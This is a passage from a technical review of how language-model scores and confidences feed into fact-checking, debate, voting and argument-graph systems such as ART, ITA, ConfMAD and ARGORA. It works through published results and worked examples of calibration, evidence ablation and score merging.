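A fact-checking experiment by Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, shows how to look for this problem. Their model reads a document, gives a verdict on a claim and cites the sentences it relied on. They then delete those sentences and ask again. A model that relies on the document should switch to "not enough information". They measure sensitivity as

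sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion / original accuracy)

where accuracy still means agreement with the original true or false label. The table gives results, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia.

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 43.8 |
| Fine-tuned on claims with evidence | 96.2 | 10.8 |
| Also trained on claims with the evidence removed | 95.7 | 99.1 |

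Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but much less dependent on the evidence it cited. Its sensitivity to deleting that evidence fell from 43.8% to 10.8%. Sensitivity should not always be 100%, because some documents contain further evidence after the first deletion. Still, the size of the drop suggests that any system trained only to predict the correct label may come to rely less on the evidence it cites.

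A test of ITA has to replace the arguments rather than delete them, because with no arguments DF-QuAD leaves every claim at 0.5 and the verdict is always "uncertain", whichever scorer is used. For example, an experimenter could swap each supporter of a true claim for a supporter of an unrelated claim. Scores that measure evidential support should then fall close to 0, whereas scores that depend mainly on whether the claim is true would stay high.

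False arguments for true claims would be even more informative. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but "the French parliament moved there in 1998" is a bad reason to believe it. A scorer that only recognized the claim as true would give this argument a high score, while one that measured evidential weight would give it a low score. The test set would also need sound arguments for true claims and the best available arguments for false ones, so that a scorer could not pass just by giving low scores.

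A third option is to use claims whose truth the model could not have learned in training, such as statements about invented people, along with documents that settle them. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) instead prompts a model to write realistic but fabricated evidence against a claim's true label. The results are harder to interpret when the scorer learned the true label in training, because it should then give the fabricated evidence little weight.

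Deng and colleagues also offer a possible remedy. The results in their last row come from training on each claim twice, with and without its evidence. ITA's training could similarly include claims paired with irrelevant arguments and a target of 0.5. This could lower accuracy. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate, Deng and colleagues' method was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. That loss would be acceptable if the system is supposed to judge evidence and the lost verdicts had been correct only because the model had already learned the answers.

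### Costs and the meaning of a score

ART needs no labelled claims but makes more calls to the judge. With b arguments on each side of every statement, it scores each argument once and also makes b/2 comparisons per argument. Three supporters and three attackers require six scores and nine comparisons, and ten on each side require 20 scores and 100 comparisons. Wadhwa and colleagues calculate that ART's running time grows at the same rate as ArgLLM's, but they treat a step of DF-QuAD's arithmetic like a call to a language model, which is far slower in practice. The comparisons can run in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computing.

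Most of the work ITA requires comes before it is used. Its best scorer was trained on 499 labelled claims, with arguments from GPT-5. Producing the prompted scores and training the scorer took about 15 minutes on three A100 processors, or 25 minutes with the ranking and consistency terms. Training the writer took another 11 to 19 hours and brought little benefit. Once trained, the scorer needs one pass per argument and no comparisons. Changing the scoring model requires retraining, and the Gemma results suggest that the same recipe may work less well with a different model.

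Both methods also make the score harder to interpret. An argument's ART weight depends on its opponent. If two worthless arguments each score 0.1 and the supporting one wins, its weight becomes 0.55 and the other's becomes 0.05, and a claim that started at 0.5 finishes at 0.75. Someone looking at the graph would think the supporting argument was fairly strong, when the judge had only found it slightly less bad than the other.

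ITA trains the scorer to give scores that make DF-QuAD give the right answer as often as possible, although the scorer is still prompted to judge how likely an argument is to be valid. The ranking and consistency terms restore some of the score's meaning, because the better of two arguments on the same side then usually gets the higher score. On AVeriTeC, these terms raised accuracy for both Qwen scorers under DF-QuAD, but lowered it from 0.464 to 0.445 for the scorer trained on Qwen's arguments under the quadratic energy model, and from 0.404 to 0.391 for the Gemma scorer trained on Gemma's arguments. Neither term defines what a score of 0.5 means. A user who thinks 0.9 is too high for an argument can still lower it, and DF-QuAD will never move the verdict in the wrong direction, but the user has no standard for choosing the new score.

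## Votes and selections weighted by model scores

ART and ITA each use a single graph to settle a claim. Other systems collect answers or arguments from several models and use scores to decide which model to follow, how to merge overlapping arguments, or which candidate wins. If the scores come from different models, a difference in how harshly those models score can decide the result instead of cancelling out.

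### A debate decided by confidence

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) describes ConfMAD, which adds confidence scores to a debate between models. GPT-4o mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, on four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each model first answered alone, giving its reasons and a confidence score from 0 to 100. In two further rounds, the models took turns reading the whole debate, including the scores, and answering again. The system then returned the answer with the higher confidence score, or chose at random if the scores tied.

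The confidence was either a number the model generated as text or one calculated from its probabilities for the words in its answer. Lin and Hooi tested both kinds with and without correction. The best correction was Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model and benchmark on questions with known answers.

The table combines results for both pairs of models and all four benchmarks. The middle columns show how often the correct model was more confident when only one model in a pair was right, excluding ties.

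| Confidence | Before the debate | After one round | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.727 |
| Stated, uncorrected | 51% | 59% | 0.751 |
| Stated, Platt scaling | 68% | 55% | 0.763 |
| From probabilities, uncorrected | 60% | 39% | 0.744 |
| From probabilities, Platt scaling | 67% | 57% | 0.760 |

Before the debate, choosing between the models' answers by their uncorrected stated confidence was about as accurate as choosing at random. Correction helped because the models were overconfident to different degrees. Suppose one model's stated confidence is 90 for answers that are right 60% of the time, and the other's is 80 for answers that are right 75% of the time. The first model has the higher raw score, but correcting each model separately changes the scores to 60 and 75, so the second ranks higher. A single correction for both models would have kept them in the original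 order. An argument graph with scores from several models would need a separate correction for each model for the same reason.

Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the final answers in all 16 combinations of model pair, benchmark and type of confidence. Accuracy rose in 12 of them, fell in three and stayed the same in one.

The correction partly reflects which model is better at a benchmark. On BIGGSM, a set of long arithmetic problems, Phi-4 alone had an accuracy of 0.760 and GPT-4o mini 0.628. The correct model was the more confident one in only 22 of 98 disagreements with raw probabilities, compared with 84 of 103 after Platt scaling. Yet none of the debates between these two models scored above 0.748 on BIGGSM, so Phi-4 alone was more accurate. On the other three benchmarks, the debates with Platt scaling were more accurate than either model alone.

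The final choice between the two answers contributed little. With Platt scaling, the individual models' last answers were right 75.6% of the time on average for both kinds of confidence, so choosing between them at random would have given about the same accuracy. Choosing the more confident model gave 76.0% or 76.3%. In the debates without scores, the models' last answers were right 72.4% of the time on average. Most of the gain therefore came from the effect of the scores on the debate itself, where the prompt told the models to pay special attention to them. By the last round the models had settled many of their disagreements, and the corrected score was higher for the right model in only slightly more than half of the disagreements that remained after the first round.

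One published debate shows how hard it is to separate the influence of the scores from that of the reasons. The question was which crops people grew at the Yang-shao sites in China. GPT-4o mini chose "beans, millet, and maize" with a confidence of 71. Llama chose millet, cabbage and rice with a confidence of 85, and its response noted that maize comes from the Americas. GPT-4o mini then changed its answer and mentioned both the maize and the scores. In the next round it gave Llama's confidence as 92, although the debate had shown only 85 and 84.

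### Weighted votes and a model that reads the critiques

A vote uses the scores without a debate. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested several kinds of vote on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and the other subtly wrong. Each of the 14 judges picked an answer, stated its confidence and explained its choice. Most were badly overconfident. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 49.7% of the pairs, but its average confidence was about 89%.

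They compared the votes with a "fuser", a model that reads the question, both answers, and every judge's choice, confidence and explanation before giving its own verdict.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, asked once for a verdict and confidence | 77.4% |
| Majority vote | 80.0% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 80.0% |
| Vote weighted by confidence and entropy | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, majority of ten runs | 85.4% |
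| Best fuser (Qwen3-235B) | 86.3% |
| Worst fuser (GPT-4o) | 49.7% |

Weighting by confidence made no difference to accuracy, probably because most of the weights were nearly equal. For example, if five judges choose the first answer with a confidence of 0.85 and four choose the second with 0.95, the totals are 4.25 and 3.80, so the majority still wins. Log-odds weights would give totals of 8.7 and 11.8, and the minority would win. That would be the right result if these judges' confidences were accurate, but they were not.

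The entropy-weighted vote divides each judge's confidence by entropy, which measures how uncertain the judge is. If the entropy is calculated from the stated confidence, the totals in the example are 10.1 and 19.1, so this method favours confident judges even more than log odds do. The entropy-weighted vote got six more pairs right than the majority vote.

Confidence also fails as a weight when an inaccurate judge reports high confidence. Mistral Nemo was right on only 20.3% of pairs, yet 89% of its stated confidences were within ten points of 0 or 100. Weighting its votes by its actual accuracy would make each vote count against the answer it chose. However, 20.3% is so far below chance that some of its answers may have been marked wrong for other reasons, such as an unusable format.

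The best fuser, Qwen3-235B, did better than every vote. It overturned the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12, so the explanations evidently contained information that the votes and confidences left out. GPT-4o, given the same material, overturned the majority correctly on six pairs and wrongly on 112, though it could have reached 80% by always following the majority. Of the 12 fusers, three beat the best vote and seven did worse than a simple majority. A designer would need to test a model on claims with known answers to find out whether it would do better or worse than a vote.

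DeepSeek-R1, run ten times with some randomness, got only three fewer pairs right than the best fuser. Tian and colleagues report this result separately and do not compare it with the votes. The result suggests that repeated runs of a strong judge can help more than adding weaker judges, at least when much of the strong judge's error is random.

These results differ from those of Han and colleagues, whose formula was more accurate than DeepSeek's reading of the same argument graph. That formula combined detailed scores for arguments and links, whereas the votes on JudgeBench used only one choice and one confidence from each judge. Results also depend on how good the fuser is, since the best and worst fusers were 37 percentage points apart.

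### Merging arguments from several models

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, combine whole argument graphs instead of votes. Their claims are predictions from two forecasting websites, 2,923 from Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus, whose outcomes are now known. Several copies of ArgLLM, each running on a different model or using different news articles, build separate graphs for the same claim. The system merges the graphs in three steps:

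1. It compares arguments that support the same statement, or attack the same statement, by the similarity of their meaning.
2. If the similarity is at least 0.5, it merges them into one argument, which keeps the supporters and attackers of both.
3. It gives the merged argument either the average or the maximum of the original base scores, and DF-QuAD then computes the verdict as usual.

Merging paraphrased objections stops a paraphrase from counting as new evidence, but averaging their scores can make a repeated objection strengthen the claim it attacks. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with a supporter at 0.80 and an attacker at 0.70, so it ends at 0.55. A second model then makes the same objection and scores it 0.20. If the two objections are counted separately, the claim falls to 0.52. Averaging merges them into one attacker at 0.45, which raises the claim to 0.675. DF-QuAD guarantees that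 an added attacker never strengthens a claim, but the guarantee no longer holds when objections are merged this way. Taking the maximum score instead keeps the attacker at 0.70 and the claim at 0.55.

The main test of combining models used all 15 possible pairs of six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. The table counts how often the merged graph was more accurate than both models in the pair, across the two datasets and with one layer of arguments. The published accuracies are whole percentages, so the "equal" column includes some results that differ slightly.

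| Claim's own score | Merged scores | Better than both | Equal to the better one | Worse than the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | Average | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Maximum | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Estimated | Average | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Estimated | Maximum | 5 | 9 | 16 |

Combining two models' arguments therefore rarely beat using the better model alone, though a designer may not know in advance which model is better. Gorur and colleagues describe the results more favourably because a merged graph often beat at least one of its two models. With averaged scores, the merged graph beat both models only when the models also rated the claim itself. The system then averages two direct ratings of the claim, which may explain the improvement better than the arguments do.

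On the Metaculus claims, adding evidence helped more than combining models. With the claim's score set to 0.5 and one layer of arguments, the six models' average accuracy was 72% when they wrote arguments from memory and 78% when they had *New York Times* abstracts. On the Good Judgment Open claims, the same abstracts lowered average accuracy slightly.

Using the abstracts themselves as arguments gave only 43% accuracy on Good Judgment Open when the claim started at 0.5. Gorur and colleagues attribute this to the abstracts' very low base scores, because a news abstract does not read like an argument. A useful news report could therefore get little weight because of its form. But low scores alone can't explain the 43%, because when the claim starts at 0.5, the verdict depends on which side is stronger, even if both are weak.

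Gorur and colleagues also merged three graphs, one written from memory and two from different newspapers, and report more consistent gains, but some of these results are hard to interpret. With Mixtral writing the graph from memory, they tried six models for the *New York Times* graph. For ten of the 12 combinations of dataset and model used for the *Guardian* graph, the published accuracies are identical across all six models and both merging rules. Either the *New York Times* arguments almost never affected a verdict or the table contains an error.

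### Why the highest score is often a lucky one

Taking the maximum score favours the side with more ratings. Suppose three models make the same supporting argument and one model makes an attacking argument. All four arguments deserve a score of 0.60, but each score has an independent random error, so the highest score is equally likely to belong to any of them. If the claim starts at 0.5 and the system merges the supporting arguments by taking their maximum score, it will call the claim true 75% of the time, even though the two sides are equally good. Averaging the supporting scores would reduce that to 50% if errors are as likely to be too high as too low.

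The same problem affects any system that generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose ten answers should all score 0.60 and the scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest score will average about 0.75, so the chosen answer will look much better than it is. With a hundred equally good answers, the highest score will average about 0.85.

Random error also often keeps the best answer from being selected. If one of the ten answers deserves 0.70 and the rest deserve 0.60, the better answer scores highest only about 34% of the time. Averaging four independent ratings of each answer raises that to about 67%. But averaging also makes an answer that the scorer consistently overrates more likely to win, because it reduces only the random error.

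The forecasting results do not show the predicted harm. In the one-layer tests with the claim at 0.5, the maximum was more accurate than the average for 18 of the 30 combinations of model pair and dataset, and less accurate for six. When the models rated the claim, the average was more accurate for eight combinations and the maximum for six. Gorur and colleagues conclude from their wider set of experiments that averaging generally works better. With only two models, the maximum has few chances to select a score that is too high by chance. It also keeps one model's overly low score from reducing the combined score of a good argument that both models made, which may have mattered more.

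### Competing answers and a second judgement

*ARGORA* describes a system in which three "experts", copies of one language model with different instructions, each propose an answer. Each distinct answer gets its own graph. The experts support or attack the answers, review one another's arguments and reply to attacks on their own arguments. The system selects the answer with the highest final strength.

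The model that runs the discussion assigns the base scores by rating each argument on relevance to the task, supporting evidence and logical soundness. The designers separated these criteria because some arguments chose an option without giving a reason, while others gave sensible reasons without choosing an option. Averaging the three scores loses this distinction, since an argument with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 gets the same weight as one that scores 0.6 on all three.

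They also found that the model gave too many scores of exactly 0 or 1 and rated most other arguments between 0.8 and 1. The system therefore excludes 0 and 1, and its prompt defines 0.5 as the score for an adequate argument and gives 0.30 to 0.70 as the expected range for most scores. This reduces saturation under DF-QuAD but does not make the model better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

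With GPT-4o mini in every role, ARGORA averaged 0.649 accuracy across seven question sets, compared with 0.627 for a majority vote over three GPT-4o mini answers to a similar reasoning prompt. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, from 0.824 to 0.882. However, the vote was a weak baseline because all the experiments ran at temperature 0, where three answers to the same prompt differ very little and voting has few random errors to correct. ARGORA also makes many more model calls than the vote.

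The main results include no constant-score control, but they do include a test of the graph's contribution. For each question, the test compares the answer that had the highest base score before the discussion was counted to the answer that won afterwards. The discussion changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong on six of the seven sets. The exception was a set of puzzles about where people would look for objects.

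When the experts had proposed both right and wrong answers to a question, the final strength of the strongest right answer exceeded that of the strongest wrong one by an average of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.02 to 0.05 on the murder mysteries, the graduate-level science questions and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a general knowledge test. These smaller gaps are no larger than the variation from repeated scoring in the essay and public-administration experiments, so a second run could plausibly produce different winners on some questions.

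ARGORA can also override the graph's result. The model that ran the discussion reads a shortened transcript, without the scores or the graph, and gives its own confidence in each answer. If it prefers a different answer from the graph's winner, and its confidence in that answer is sufficiently higher than the graph-based confidence in the winner, ARGORA looks for a single link whose removal would make the model's preferred answer win. It removes the link only if the closer agreement with the model outweighs the change to the strength values in the graph.

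With DF-QuAD, the override barely changed accuracy. It lost one correct answer on MMLU-Pro, gained two on medical questions and one on graduate-level science, and left the other four totals unchanged, for a net gain of two out of 2,454 questions. One likely reason is that the second judgement comes from the same model as the scores and shares many of their errors. The override also weakens the explanation. The edited graph supports the new answer, but the link was removed because the model preferred that answer.

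### Evidence from systems in use

Akhtar and Freeman's data-governance software is closer to a workplace tool than the systems tested on benchmarks are. The agent that writes an argument also supplies its base score, and nothing outside the agent checks for self-preference. The software's formula also changes the score of an argument that has no supporters or attackers, mapping the range from 0 to 1 onto 0.50 to 0.73. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), produces the same range.

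The arguments stay in the same order, so choosing the highest score would give the same result as before. But a threshold of 0.5 would be useless because every isolated argument would reach it. A reader might also mistake 0.50 for moderate support when the agent had given the argument no credit.

There is almost no evidence on whether scores of this kind improve verdicts in practice. The accuracy figures for ArgLLM, MArgE, ART, ITA, ConfMAD and the forecasting system all come from datasets with known answers, not from the daily work of fact-checkers or evidence reviewers. A working service would also face unsettled claims, changing sources, and users who may not notice a bad score. Measuring its accuracy would require independent checks on a random sample of its verdicts, including those no user had questioned.

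A more realistic test of ARGORA used only one case, a generated report of a ransomware attack on a fictitious company. The report contained planted inconsistencies, such as a web address for the attackers that included the victim's name. ARGORA, running on three copies of Qwen3-14B, identified the inconsistencies and classified the report as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS 120B and a single copy of Qwen3-14B all classified it as real. The test included no genuine report, so a system that classified every report as fabricated would also have been correct.
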